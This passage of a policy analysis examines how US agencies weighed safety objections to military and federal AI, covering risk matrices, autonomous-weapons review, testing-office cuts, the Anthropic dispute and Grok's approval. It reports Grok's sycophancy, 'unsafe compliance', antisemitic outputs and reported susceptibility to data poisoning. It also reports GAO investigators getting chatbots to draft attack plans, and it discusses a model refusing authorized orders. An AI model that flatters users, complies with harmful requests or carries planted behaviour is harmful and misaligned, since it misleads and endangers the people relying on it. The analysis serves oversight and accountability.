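The brake makes the truck about a hundred times safer without changing who must sign. Adding the fences then improves safety only tenfold but moves the decision down a level, because the categories are wide and the result happened to cross a boundary. The figures assume the radar and the camera fail independently. If the same bush hides a soldier from both, the brake helps much less.

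The signer should also see the risk for the whole fleet. If each of 1,000 trucks has a 0.04% chance of killing someone, there is about a 33% chance that at least one of them will.

Local commands can be stricter than the standard. One Air Force test complex treats every Serious risk as High under a May 2026 supplement, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026).

### When nobody knows the failure rate

The tester in this example had a failure rate to use. Suppose the vendor updates the software, and the new version passes 3,000 trials without a miss. By the 3/n rule, it could still miss one person in 1,000. Without the brake or the fences, that would give each truck an 18% chance of killing someone, which is a High risk. But the true rate could also be low enough to make the accident Improbable and the risk Medium. The test alone therefore doesn't show which of the three levels the signature must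 come from.

More testing won't settle the matter, because the Army would need about 600,000 accident-free trials to show that the accident is Remote and about 600 million to show that it is Improbable.

A programme manager who wants to keep the decision can pick a low enough estimate from this range. The Pentagon could prevent that by rating each hazard at its upper bound, so that missing evidence moves the decision to someone more senior. A tester who objected that the system needed more testing would then affect who signs, even without having found a fault. However, almost any AI system that could kill someone would start as a High risk, so the acquisition chiefs would have many cases to review. Programmes could reduce that number by making accidents less severe, for example by limiting the truck to walking pace.

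MIL-STD-882E already partly addresses this by rating software on how much control it has, as well as on probability. Its five categories range from software that acts before anyone can intervene to software with no effect on safety. For the most critical functions, engineers must analyse the requirements, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they don't finish this work, they must record the software's contribution to risk as High.

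This suits AI better than a guessed probability does, but reading a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour, which depends on millions or billions of numbers learned in training. A programme could complete a code review without finding out how the truck responds to crouching soldiers.

Under the control categories, a programme can also get a lower risk rating by arguing that its software only informs a human operator. If the operator has other ways to avoid an accident, unfinished safety work counts as a Medium risk even where the accident could be fatal, and the programme manager can sign off on it. Homeland Security took dozens of uses out of the high-impact category with a similar argument, that the AI only supported a human decision. In both settings, an objector should ask whether the human has the time and information to disagree with the machine.

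The matrix is for accidents, so it does not suit an objection that an enemy could break into a system, as with NGC2, or that a use is unlawful. In 2024 a technical group identified 62 gaps in the standard, according to NDIA slides, and the Air Force planned to write revision F if the services agreed to it.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires officials far above the programme level to approve some autonomous weapons. The directive dates from 2012 and was revised in January 2023. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. The directive exempts some types from senior review, such as supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship.

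The review happens twice for the weapons it does cover (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. A supporting working group includes the department's lawyers, its AI chief and its independent testing office, so a tester's objection can reach the officials who approve the weapon.

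Requiring three signatures can stop many bad decisions if the signers judge independently. In the earlier example of waivers, each official approved 40% of unjustified requests and 90% of justified ones. Three such officials judging independently would all approve about 6% of the unjustified requests and 73% of the justified ones. In practice they probably read the same staff paper, which would make the review less effective than this.

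The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, which otherwise requires three signatures, in cases of "urgent military need". The weapon still needs a legal review. Congress has since required the department to report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The committees may therefore learn of a waiver only after soldiers have begun using the weapon.

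It is hard to tell how well the review works, because the department may hardly have used it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the department had waived the review for those that had.

NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive by early September 2026 and annual reviews after that. No updated version appears to be public. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for a broader definition that treats the software linking sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for an update instead of a rewrite. The definition matters to objectors because software that recommends targets to a human may not trigger the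 senior review, even if the human approves almost every recommendation.

### The Barrier Removal Board

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

Hegseth wrote in the memo that the department must eliminate "blockers" in processes including test and evaluation, authorizations to operate, contracting and hiring, as well as limits on data sharing. He told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". He also ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements" and to escalate other obstacles.

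That power is broad. The board can't waive an act of Congress, such as the law requiring operational tests of major weapons, but MIL-STD-882, most of the detailed steps towards security approval and Directive 3000.09 are all policy. The directive reserves waivers of its senior review for the deputy secretary, while the strategy lets the board waive non-statutory requirements without listing any exceptions. If the board waived the review, the department might argue that this was not a waiver under the directive and that it had no duty to tell Congress. Hegseth should rule out that argument in writing.

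The strategy does not require the board to consult whoever set a requirement, hear from staff who want to keep it, or publish what it waives. A civilian chief AI officer who waives a safeguard must at least report the waiver to the White House and normally publish a summary.

Hegseth set a stricter deadline for people who refuse requests. Anyone who denies the AI chief's request for data must justify the denial within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can fix the problem or send it to the deputy secretary. Asking for reasons within a week is fair, but it would be fairer if officials who overrule a security or privacy objection also had to give their reasons.

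The under secretary also has many overlapping powers. The department's AI chief reports to this official, who established the board, receives monthly reports on how fast AI projects are moving, and is one of the three people who must approve an autonomous weapon before its development begins.

### The case for speed

The department argues that delay itself endangers soldiers. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says the department now treats barriers to AI development as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". In GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says, "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

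There is a good argument for faster authorization. If authorization takes six months and the vendor retires the model after 14, soldiers can use it for eight months, and for much of that time an opponent may have something newer. Many approval steps also repeat work another service has done. The strategy calls for services to share more of these approvals, which should save time without removing a check.

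Counting delay as an operational risk is also reasonable, because an official can then compare it with the risk of a fault. But Hegseth settled the comparison in advance by calling slowness the greater danger. Even if that is true on average, an official can't infer from it whether to field a particular model with a particular fault. The strategy requires measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but not of errors or near misses. Officials will therefore find it easier to show the harm a delay caused than any harm it prevented.

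Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the strategy would "pressure" contractors to move fast, as Kirkland (2026) reported in *Professor*. The pressure on the department's own staff may matter more. Once a board can waive testing, project leaders can bargain over it instead of treating it as the default. Retirements, buyouts and layoffs have also shrunk the acquisition workforce, leaving fewer people to judge each request. The strategy also required that, within 180 days, all contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". Under those terms, the government has to decide which lawful uses are unwise.

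None of the main accounts of the board identifies a requirement it has waived. Its critics would have little to complain about if it had waived only duplicate forms, but their concerns would be justified if it had waived the safety tests for a targeting tool. The department could publish a list of waived requirements, giving only the type of requirement and the type of system for classified entries.

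The strategy also made the 30-day target for deploying new models a primary criterion for buying them. Strictly speaking, the department must be able to deploy that fast but doesn't have to deploy every model, so an official can still hold back a version that fails a test.

Thirty days allow about 20 working days of testing. A specialist who checks 200 answers a day could check 4,000 in that time, enough to support a claim that the error rate is below roughly one in 1,300. That rate would be acceptable for drafting routine emails but not for the driverless truck. The department could gain time by starting its tests before a model's public release.

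### The independent testing office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is supposed to give an independent assessment when a service wants to field a weapon despite its own testers' doubts. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

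The director can't veto a weapon, but by law a major programme can't go into full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department can override a bad report, but it can't withhold the report from Congress.

Hegseth ordered cuts to the office on 27 May 2025. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good systems. The office would keep 30 civilians, 15 military staff and at most one senior executive, and it had seven days to end its contractor support. Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

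GAO audited the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June. The order cut the office's authorized civilian posts from 126, of which only 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 the office was back up to 45.

| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
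|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

GAO's breakdown for May covers only 89 of the 126 posts. Military Times reported that the reorganization also abolished two directorates, one of which had handled emerging technologies.

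The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or been cancelled. The office dropped others because it decided they no longer needed oversight, but being short-staffed gave it an obvious reason to decide that.

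Each post has more programmes to cover, even though the list is shorter. There were about 2.1 programmes per authorized civilian post before the cuts, 5.8 just after them and 3.8 counting the posts restored by January. These ratios are rough because some posts are administrative.

The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

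Its senior deputies used to rank roughly level with two-star generals in dealings with the services. Military Times reported that more junior staff now do those jobs in addition to their own. They will probably find it harder to tell a general that a weapon isn't ready.

GAO described a greater risk of hidden faults but did not confirm that any had reached troops. The department can fairly cite the lack of a confirmed case, but it is weak evidence because faults in new weapons can take years to appear and fewer people are now looking for them.

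Spread over the 265 programmes on the old list, the promised saving of $300 million a year is about $1.1 million per programme. The cuts make sense only if the oversight they removed was worth less than that. For a major weapon, finding one serious fault before production could easily be worth more. The department may have had evidence that the lost work was worth little, but Warren and other members of Congress complained in August 2026 that it had never shown them any. It had also missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the cuts affected testing.

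Weaker testing may affect AI systems more than other weapons. The services can develop new technology through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, which falls outside the testing office's formal mandate. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, and its staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid tests. An article in War on the Rocks argues that neither the office nor the AI chief's responsible-AI team can now independently evaluate generative AI, partly because the models change every few months. The office's cyber staffing has almost fully recovered, which should help it find security flaws but not cases where a model misreads a scene.

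The public can also see less of the office's work. By 31 July 2026 the department had removed all the unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Staff who object to a system often need to know how earlier versions performed, and those reports were one of the few sources they could read without special access.

### Claude at the National Security Agency

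In 2026 the White House reportedly let an intelligence agency use Anthropic's AI while the Pentagon was trying to remove it from its own systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over Claude's terms of use. Axios reported that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on banning its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The designation let the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

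In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model. The New York Times later reported, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had personally approved the arrangement because the intelligence agencies didn't have enough of the newest Nvidia chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Mythos could run on older chips. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* adds that the White House approved $9 billion for classified data centres.

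Neither side's position was an internal safety objection. Anthropic's concerns were partly about safety, but they came from a vendor and took the form of contract terms. The Pentagon's objection came from its leaders and was about control. The department feared, in the words of the appeals judge Gregory Katsas, that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized. That fear has a safety element, because a model that refuses an order mid-operation could get people killed. But it concerns what the company might do, and it didn't depend on testing Claude's error rate.

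The courts have disagreed about whether the fear was genuine. The Pentagon had used two legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review, and the second designation appears to remain in force.

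The NSA's use of Mythos is some evidence that the government did not consider the risk intolerable, but it doesn't prove that the Pentagon was insincere. An agency might safely run a model on a closed network, where the company can't alter it after delivery, and still not want it built into weapons. It is also reasonable to accept a risk for a while when there are few alternatives.

A decision on those grounds should come with limits, and the public accounts of Wiles's approval don't describe any. If the NSA needs Mythos because it lacks newer chips, the approval should expire once the new data centres can run something else, unless someone makes a fresh case for renewing it. The approval should also record why a danger that justified removing Claude from the rest of the department was acceptable at the NSA. Wiles outranked the objectors politically, but a White House chief of staff is outside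 the military chain of command and doesn't normally testify to Congress. The defence committees may therefore find it hard to question the person who reportedly accepted the risk.

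## The approval of Grok for US federal and classified use

When the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems in early 2026, it turned to suppliers including xAI, the AI company owned by Elon Musk, a former adviser to President Trump. Government staff had been objecting to xAI's chatbot, Grok, for more than a year. Most public information about their objections comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relied largely on unnamed sources.

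### The NSA's review and the 2025 contract

In November 2024 the NSA carried out a classified review of several large language models. The Journal's unnamed sources said the agency found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude, and that this deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. It is not known what the concerns were or which version of Grok they applied to.

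The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office also declined to pursue any use of Grok during the Biden administration. The reasons, again from unnamed sources, were more specific. Staff found it hard to trace the data xAI had used to train the model. They thought that the model's safeguards were weak, that it did not follow federal standards for responsible AI, and that xAI had made too little use of red teams to attack it. xAI could have answered the complaint about red teams by running more tests and sharing the results, but it is not known whether it did.

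In July 2025, under the Trump administration, the same office awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, with similar awards to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The office does not appear to have explained why it changed its mind. xAI had released newer models by then, which would have been a good reason to reconsider. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited an NBC News report in which a former defence employee said xAI was added to the group late. A late addition may get less scrutiny than its rivals, but this is one person's account and doesn't show that anyone skipped a test.

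### GSA drops Grok and takes it back

The General Services Administration (GSA) was also working toward a deal with xAI that summer. In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on Musk's social network, X, and called itself "MechaHitler". Someone had apparently added an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from certain claims. xAI apologized and blamed a code update.

GSA left Grok out of the AI deals it announced in August, and a reseller removed Grok from its federal listings. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reports that sources told WIRED the agreement failed because of the remarks. GSA said only that a model's absence was not "a final determination".

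Meanwhile GSA's new AI safety team was testing the model. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. The team ran Grok without standing instructions, then with ordinary ones, then with ones designed to provoke bad behaviour, and planned to take the results to a safety board. A changed instruction had apparently triggered the fault, and this was a good way to investigate it because the tests could help show whether the problem was in the model or in the instructions.

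GSA's leaders told staff in an email that the White House wanted Grok back in the government's purchasing catalogue as soon as possible, according to *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, Particle.news' summary of WIRED's reporting. Grok 3 and Grok 4 then reappeared in the catalogue. In September, GSA announced that any agency could buy Grok 4 and a faster version, Grok 4 Fast, for 42 cents until March 2027.

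An unnamed GSA official explained the approval in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The safety team tried to reproduce the reported faults in Grok 3 and Grok 4, tested both models for systematic bias and looked for the cause. After seeing the results, the chief data officer's office decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines.

The official gave the fullest public answer to an objection of any official in the case, naming the versions and describing a test aimed at the fault. But GSA published neither the results nor the guidelines, and the official did not mention any test of Grok 4 Fast, which the deal also covered. Staff also knew which result the White House wanted, which is a reason to publish the data even though it doesn't make the result wrong.

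GSA went on selling Grok to other agencies while keeping it off its own USAi platform. Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* attributed Grok's absence from the platform to continuing safety tests. The Journal's sources said that Grok was still missing in February 2026, largely because of safety concerns, and that GSA officials had recently received orders to put xAI's logo on the site anyway.

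GSA could defend this split because an agency that buys Grok still has to authorize it. However, a small agency with no testers of its own will probably take the listing as a sign that GSA is satisfied with Grok, and the 42-cent price gives it little reason to hesitate. GSA should give every buyer its test results, but it is not known whether it does.

### The warnings of early 2026

By February a GSA team that studies AI had sent top agency officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The Journal quoted the report's conclusion that the failures went beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". According to Futurism's summary of the Journal's article, GSA staff also considered Grok sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they want to hear, and the concerns reached GSA's head, Ed Forst.

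This report and the September clearance could both be right. "Unguarded configurations" probably means Grok running without protective instructions, as in the first of Whitman's tests. A model can behave badly without them and acceptably once an agency adds its own instructions and filters. Any approval should then depend on those protections, and the agency should have to show that it has them.

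xAI's owner had conceded part of the point. After the July 2025 posts, Musk said that Grok could be "too compliant to user prompts", as J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen recalls in Branch, in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment*.

Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, told the Journal on the record that GSA rigorously evaluates models, including xAI's, that it had "followed established procedures" and that it was determined to "keep it on schedule", apparently meaning in the purchasing catalogue. An agency can follow its procedures and still reach the wrong answer, so the reply doesn't establish whether the finding about unsafe compliance was correct. Gruenbaum had promoted the deal when GSA announced it.

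At the Pentagon, the responsible-AI team led by Matthew Johnson raised the objections. In memos, the team described safety problems with Grok and questioned whether it met the government's ethics and standards, according to the Journal's anonymous sources. The memos went up the chain of command, but it is not known who read them or whether anyone answered. Johnson stepped down in mid-February, partly out of concern that safety had become an afterthought, the same sources said. When the Journal asked, Johnson pointed to a LinkedIn post that praised the team for delivering despite "impossible situations".

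People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the Journal that recent tests had found it more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or slanted material in the data a model draws on, so that the model later repeats the falsehood or behaves as the attacker wants. Moving the model to a closed military network would not undo poisoning that happened during training. If the earlier complaint about untraceable training data is correct, nobody can check all of Grok's sources for planted material.

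In December 2025, the Pentagon signed an agreement to put Grok on GenAI.mil, its platform for everyday AI use. In its release, the War Department promised users live information from X, which could give an attacker another way in because anyone can post there. In January, Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, that Grok would join Google's AI on the department's network, and he published the strategy under which officials were to remove "blockers". In the week of 23 February, the Pentagon still agreed to let Grok run in classified systems. GigaLaw's *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot* notes that the warnings came before this agreement. It is not known who accepted the risk.

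When asked about the warnings, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell defended the supplier but did not address the memos. He said the department was "excited" to have xAI, which he called one of America's "national champion" AI companies.

### The case for using Grok

The Pentagon had reasons to want Grok apart from Musk's connections. xAI had agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused to do. In February, Google and OpenAI had approval only for unclassified work. The Pentagon was about to lose Claude and needed a replacement on its classified networks, and having several suppliers would make it less dependent on any one. Commanders had to deal with this urgency even though the Pentagon had created much of it.

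US officials had also found Grok effective at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games, according to people the Journal did not name. This may reflect the same readiness to go along with requests that worried GSA, since a more guarded model may refuse to play a ruthless enemy commander or may soften the part. If so, the finding supports a narrow approval for war games that use invented or carefully limited data. It is a poor reason to let Grok help choose real targets.

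Gregory Allen of CSIS, who used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told the Journal that he did not consider Grok and Claude "peers in performance" across everything the department needs. He was judging the models of February 2026, which both companies have since replaced. His assessment means the Pentagon was probably accepting somewhat lower quality, as well as more risk, in return for freer terms.

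### Grok in the strikes on Iran

The public learned through a lawsuit about air pollution that the military had used Grok in wartime. The NAACP, a civil-rights organization, had sued xAI over gas turbines that power one of the company's data centres. On 15 June 2026 the Justice Department asked a federal court in Mississippi to dismiss the case (Kolodny, 2026, *DOJ assists Musk’s xAI in NAACP air pollution suit*). In support, it filed a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief.

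Stanley said that Grok was already in use within Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting system. According to Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), Stanley credited Maven with enabling US forces to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Fields (2026), in *Musk’s Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran*, took Stanley to be crediting Grok itself. Stanley did call the strikes a testament to "greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model".

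The difference matters because Maven first ran on Claude, and the government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war. Grok may have ranked targets, or summarized reports for staff who chose targets by other means. It is not known how many of the 2,000 targets Grok had any part in.

Stanley made the statement under oath, which is a good reason to believe that Grok was in the system. But *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the statement was meant to keep a data centre's power on. Stanley therefore had good reason to stress Grok's value and no reason to list its mistakes. The NAACP called the government's national security concerns "vague".

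### Why use in war doesn't settle the objections

Stanley's figures cover munitions and targets, not errors. If Grok had contributed to a wrong choice in 1% of cases, about 20 of the 2,000 targets would have been wrong, and the published sentence would still be true. No one has published a check of all 2,000 targets. If such a check had found no errors, the 3/n rule would support an error rate below about 0.15% for that kind of target.

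A poisoned model might also work normally until an attacker's chosen topic or phrase came up. Suppose a campaign like this would go smoothly 99% of the time with a sound model and 95% of the time with a poisoned one. An official who thought there was a 31% chance that the model was poisoned should lower that estimate only to 30% after a smooth campaign.

President Trump's reported experience with Grok is a smaller example of the same problem. In December 2025 he asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their leader, Nicolás Maduro, and it replied that many would probably celebrate, according to press reports cited in a letter from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026). Venezuelan exiles in the United States did celebrate, and Trump reportedly came away thinking Grok was "ingenious". But a sycophantic model would have given the same answer to a president considering the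 operation. To find out whether Grok was flattering him, someone would have had to ask again in a way that suggested the opposite view and see whether the answer changed.

The House letter describes an intelligence report that wrongly said a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, because its author had relied on a chatbot. US forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials found the mistake. The letter doesn't identify the chatbot. Even if it was Grok, the error would confirm the staff's objections only if investigators traced it to a fault the staff had described, since every current model makes some mistakes.

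### The launch on GenAI.mil

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon made Grok available on GenAI.mil, under the name Starshield AI's Grok for Government. The Department of War said the platform already had 1.7 million users, and suggested uses such as market research and managing supply chains. The military had used Grok in a targeting system before it offered the model to most of its office staff.

The launch came months after the early 2026 target in the December agreement. The delay was probably not specific to Grok, because ChatGPT, which had also been due to follow Google's Gemini onto the platform, arrived on the same day. The delay is therefore little evidence that the Pentagon spent the time testing Grok against the objections.

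According to the Pentagon's announcement, Grok is accredited at Impact Level 5. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, explains that this is the highest authorization for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The accreditation is a safeguard against leaks, but it concerns the environment that stores and processes the data, so it doesn't address an objection that the model is sycophantic, too compliant or poisoned.

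The announcement also doesn't mention the live feed from X that the Pentagon had promised in December. Dropping the feed would have closed one route for an attacker, but it is not known whether the Pentagon did so.

As of September, officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Without those models, suspending Grok in response to new evidence against it would be more disruptive.

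### Letters and audits

On 9 February, before the classified agreement, six senators wrote to Hegseth in a letter published by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026). They asked whether the department had reviewed Grok's earlier antisemitic and sexual content before the January announcement, and whether it had compared Grok with other models. They also asked how the department would protect service members' data, and whether X, SpaceX or anyone else outside the department would see what staff typed. They requested answers by 2 March.

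Warren's letter of 15 March contained ten questions, with answers due by 30 March. She requested the classified agreement and the department's correspondence with Musk and xAI. She asked what safeguards would prevent leaks and data poisoning, and whether the department had made xAI address the concerns of the NSA, GSA and Johnson. She also asked whether Grok would go into critical operational systems, what would stop it from contributing to wrong targeting decisions, and whether it had been through any testing and evaluation.

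No reply to either letter appears to be public. Stanley's court statement in effect answered one of Warren's questions by confirming that Grok was in a targeting system, but the published extracts don't describe the safeguards. The senators asked about access to data. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT will keep data in its own environment and not use it for training. The Pentagon's announcement about Grok contains no such promise, though the contract may.

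In October, the senior Democrats on two House committees asked for a closed briefing on matters including AI contracts and cybersecurity safeguards (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). It is not known whether they got one.

No inspector general's review of the approval appears to be public either, and GAO has not published one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined how agencies buy AI in general and recommended that they collect and apply lessons from past purchases. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that in November GAO investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them develop detailed plans for such attacks.

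That result weakens one argument against Grok, because its rivals' safeguards failed too. Branch had already argued that other models' flaws do not excuse Grok's. Branch is right that a model can be too unsafe to use however bad the alternatives are, but an official who rejects Grok will usually buy another chatbot, so how Grok compares with its rivals also matters. GAO's test did not cover data poisoning, on which government reviewers reportedly found Grok worse than the others.

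Branch wanted agencies to suspend Grok until a full review was complete, and argued that this would be routine and reversible. Suspending an office tool that agencies had barely begun to use would have caused little disruption. Suspending Grok inside a targeting system during a war would have been harder to justify without a tested replacement. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* blamed the approval on favouritism towards Musk. The White House's reported pressure on GSA is consistent with favouritism, but also with a wish to have every major American model available.

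### How sound were the decisions?

GSA and the Pentagon made separate decisions, and GSA's holds up better.

| Test of a sound decision | GSA's listing | The Pentagon's deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Was the objection specific? | Partly. The report identified a pattern and the conditions that produce it, but the test data are not public | The AI office's earlier reasons were. The details of the NSA's review and Johnson's memos are not known |
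| Did it reach the person who decided? | Reportedly yes, since the concerns reached the head of the agency | Not known |
| Did anyone test the version deployed? | Grok 4, yes, according to an unnamed official. Grok 4 Fast, not known | Not known |
| Did the official write down reasons? | Not known. The public reply cites procedure | Not known. The public replies describe benefits |
| Did the official set conditions? | Yes, the safety team's guidelines, which are not public | On GenAI.mil, a limit to unclassified data. For classified use, not known |

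The Pentagon may have better answers in classified files. It may have tested a new version of Grok for poisoning, limited what Grok could do inside Maven and recorded why the remaining risk was worth taking. If so, it could have told the senators this without revealing a weakness. It could also name the official who accepted the risk and say whether the NSA had examined the current model. The NSA's review was 21 months old when Grok reached GenAI.mil, so neither Grok's critics nor its supporters should rely on that review now.

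The Pentagon appears to have overridden its responsible-AI team, because it went ahead with Grok and nobody has reported that the team withdrew its objections. Whether that was a mistake depends on test results that outsiders haven't seen. GSA's 42-cent deal ends in March 2027. Before renewing it, the agency could rerun its safety team's tests on the version it plans to sell, with and without protective instructions, and publish the results next to the price.

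## Overrides and ignored warnings in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands

The Pentagon has not said who accepted the risk of using Grok on classified systems. In Britain, a department's top civil servant can refuse to spend money on a flawed plan until a minister orders it in writing, and the government normally publishes the order. In two scandals, one in Australia and one in the Netherlands, government lawyers and specialists warned that officials were breaking the law, but the officials carried on without any such order.

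### The ministerial direction

Each British department has an accounting officer, usually its permanent secretary, who answers to Parliament for how the department uses public money. The rules are in HM Treasury's *Managing public money* (2026). The accounting officer must test significant plans against four standards, which HM Treasury's *Accounting Officer Assessments Guidance* (2023) explains. The last column gives examples of safety objections that could fit each standard.

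| Standard | What the accounting officer asks | A safety objection that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Does the plan have a legal basis, Parliament's authority and a budget? | The use is unlawful |
| Propriety | Does it meet high standards of public conduct and Parliament's expectations? | The risks are unacceptable compared with those of the alternatives |
| Value for money | Is it better value for the public purse than the alternatives, including doing nothing? | Correcting the errors would cost more than the system saves |
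| Feasibility | Can the department carry it out accurately, sustainably and on time? | The system makes too many mistakes |

If a plan fails a standard, the accounting officer raises the problem with the minister, and they try to change the plan. If the minister wants to go ahead anyway, the accounting officer asks for a written order, called a ministerial direction. Once the minister gives it, the accounting officer carries out the plan, but the minister becomes accountable for the spending, according to the Institute for Government (2021), a London think tank. A copy of the direction goes to the Comptroller and Auditor General, the head of the National Audit Office, who can investigate. Since 2011 the government has presumed that it will publish each direction unless the matter has to stay confidential, according to its collection *Ministerial Directions*.

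In February 2026 Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, asked the prime minister for a direction on a proposed settlement, citing propriety and value for money (*Letter from Cat Little CB*). Little copied the request to the auditor and the chairs of two parliamentary committees. Starmer gave the direction the same day, saying that ending the matter was in the public interest (Starmer 2026, *Letter from the Prime Minister to Cat Little CB*).

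Between 1990 and April 2024, ministers issued 104 known directions. The Institute for Government counted 19 in 2020, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. The true total may be higher. When an MP asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, the Treasury replied that it does not publish that information (Murray, 2026, *Ministerial Powers*).

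In 2020 the business secretary issued a direction on technology, authorising officials to buy a 45% stake in OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite company, for $500 million. A guide to past cases, also called *Ministerial Directions*, describes an earlier case closer to a safety objection. In 2018 the Department for Education's permanent secretary worried that preparations for T Levels, a new set of technical qualifications, were too rushed, which led to the first direction on grounds of feasibility. The courses started in 2020 with only 1,029 students, and the department later delayed seven other courses. The delays are consistent with the warning, but they came years later and may have had other causes.

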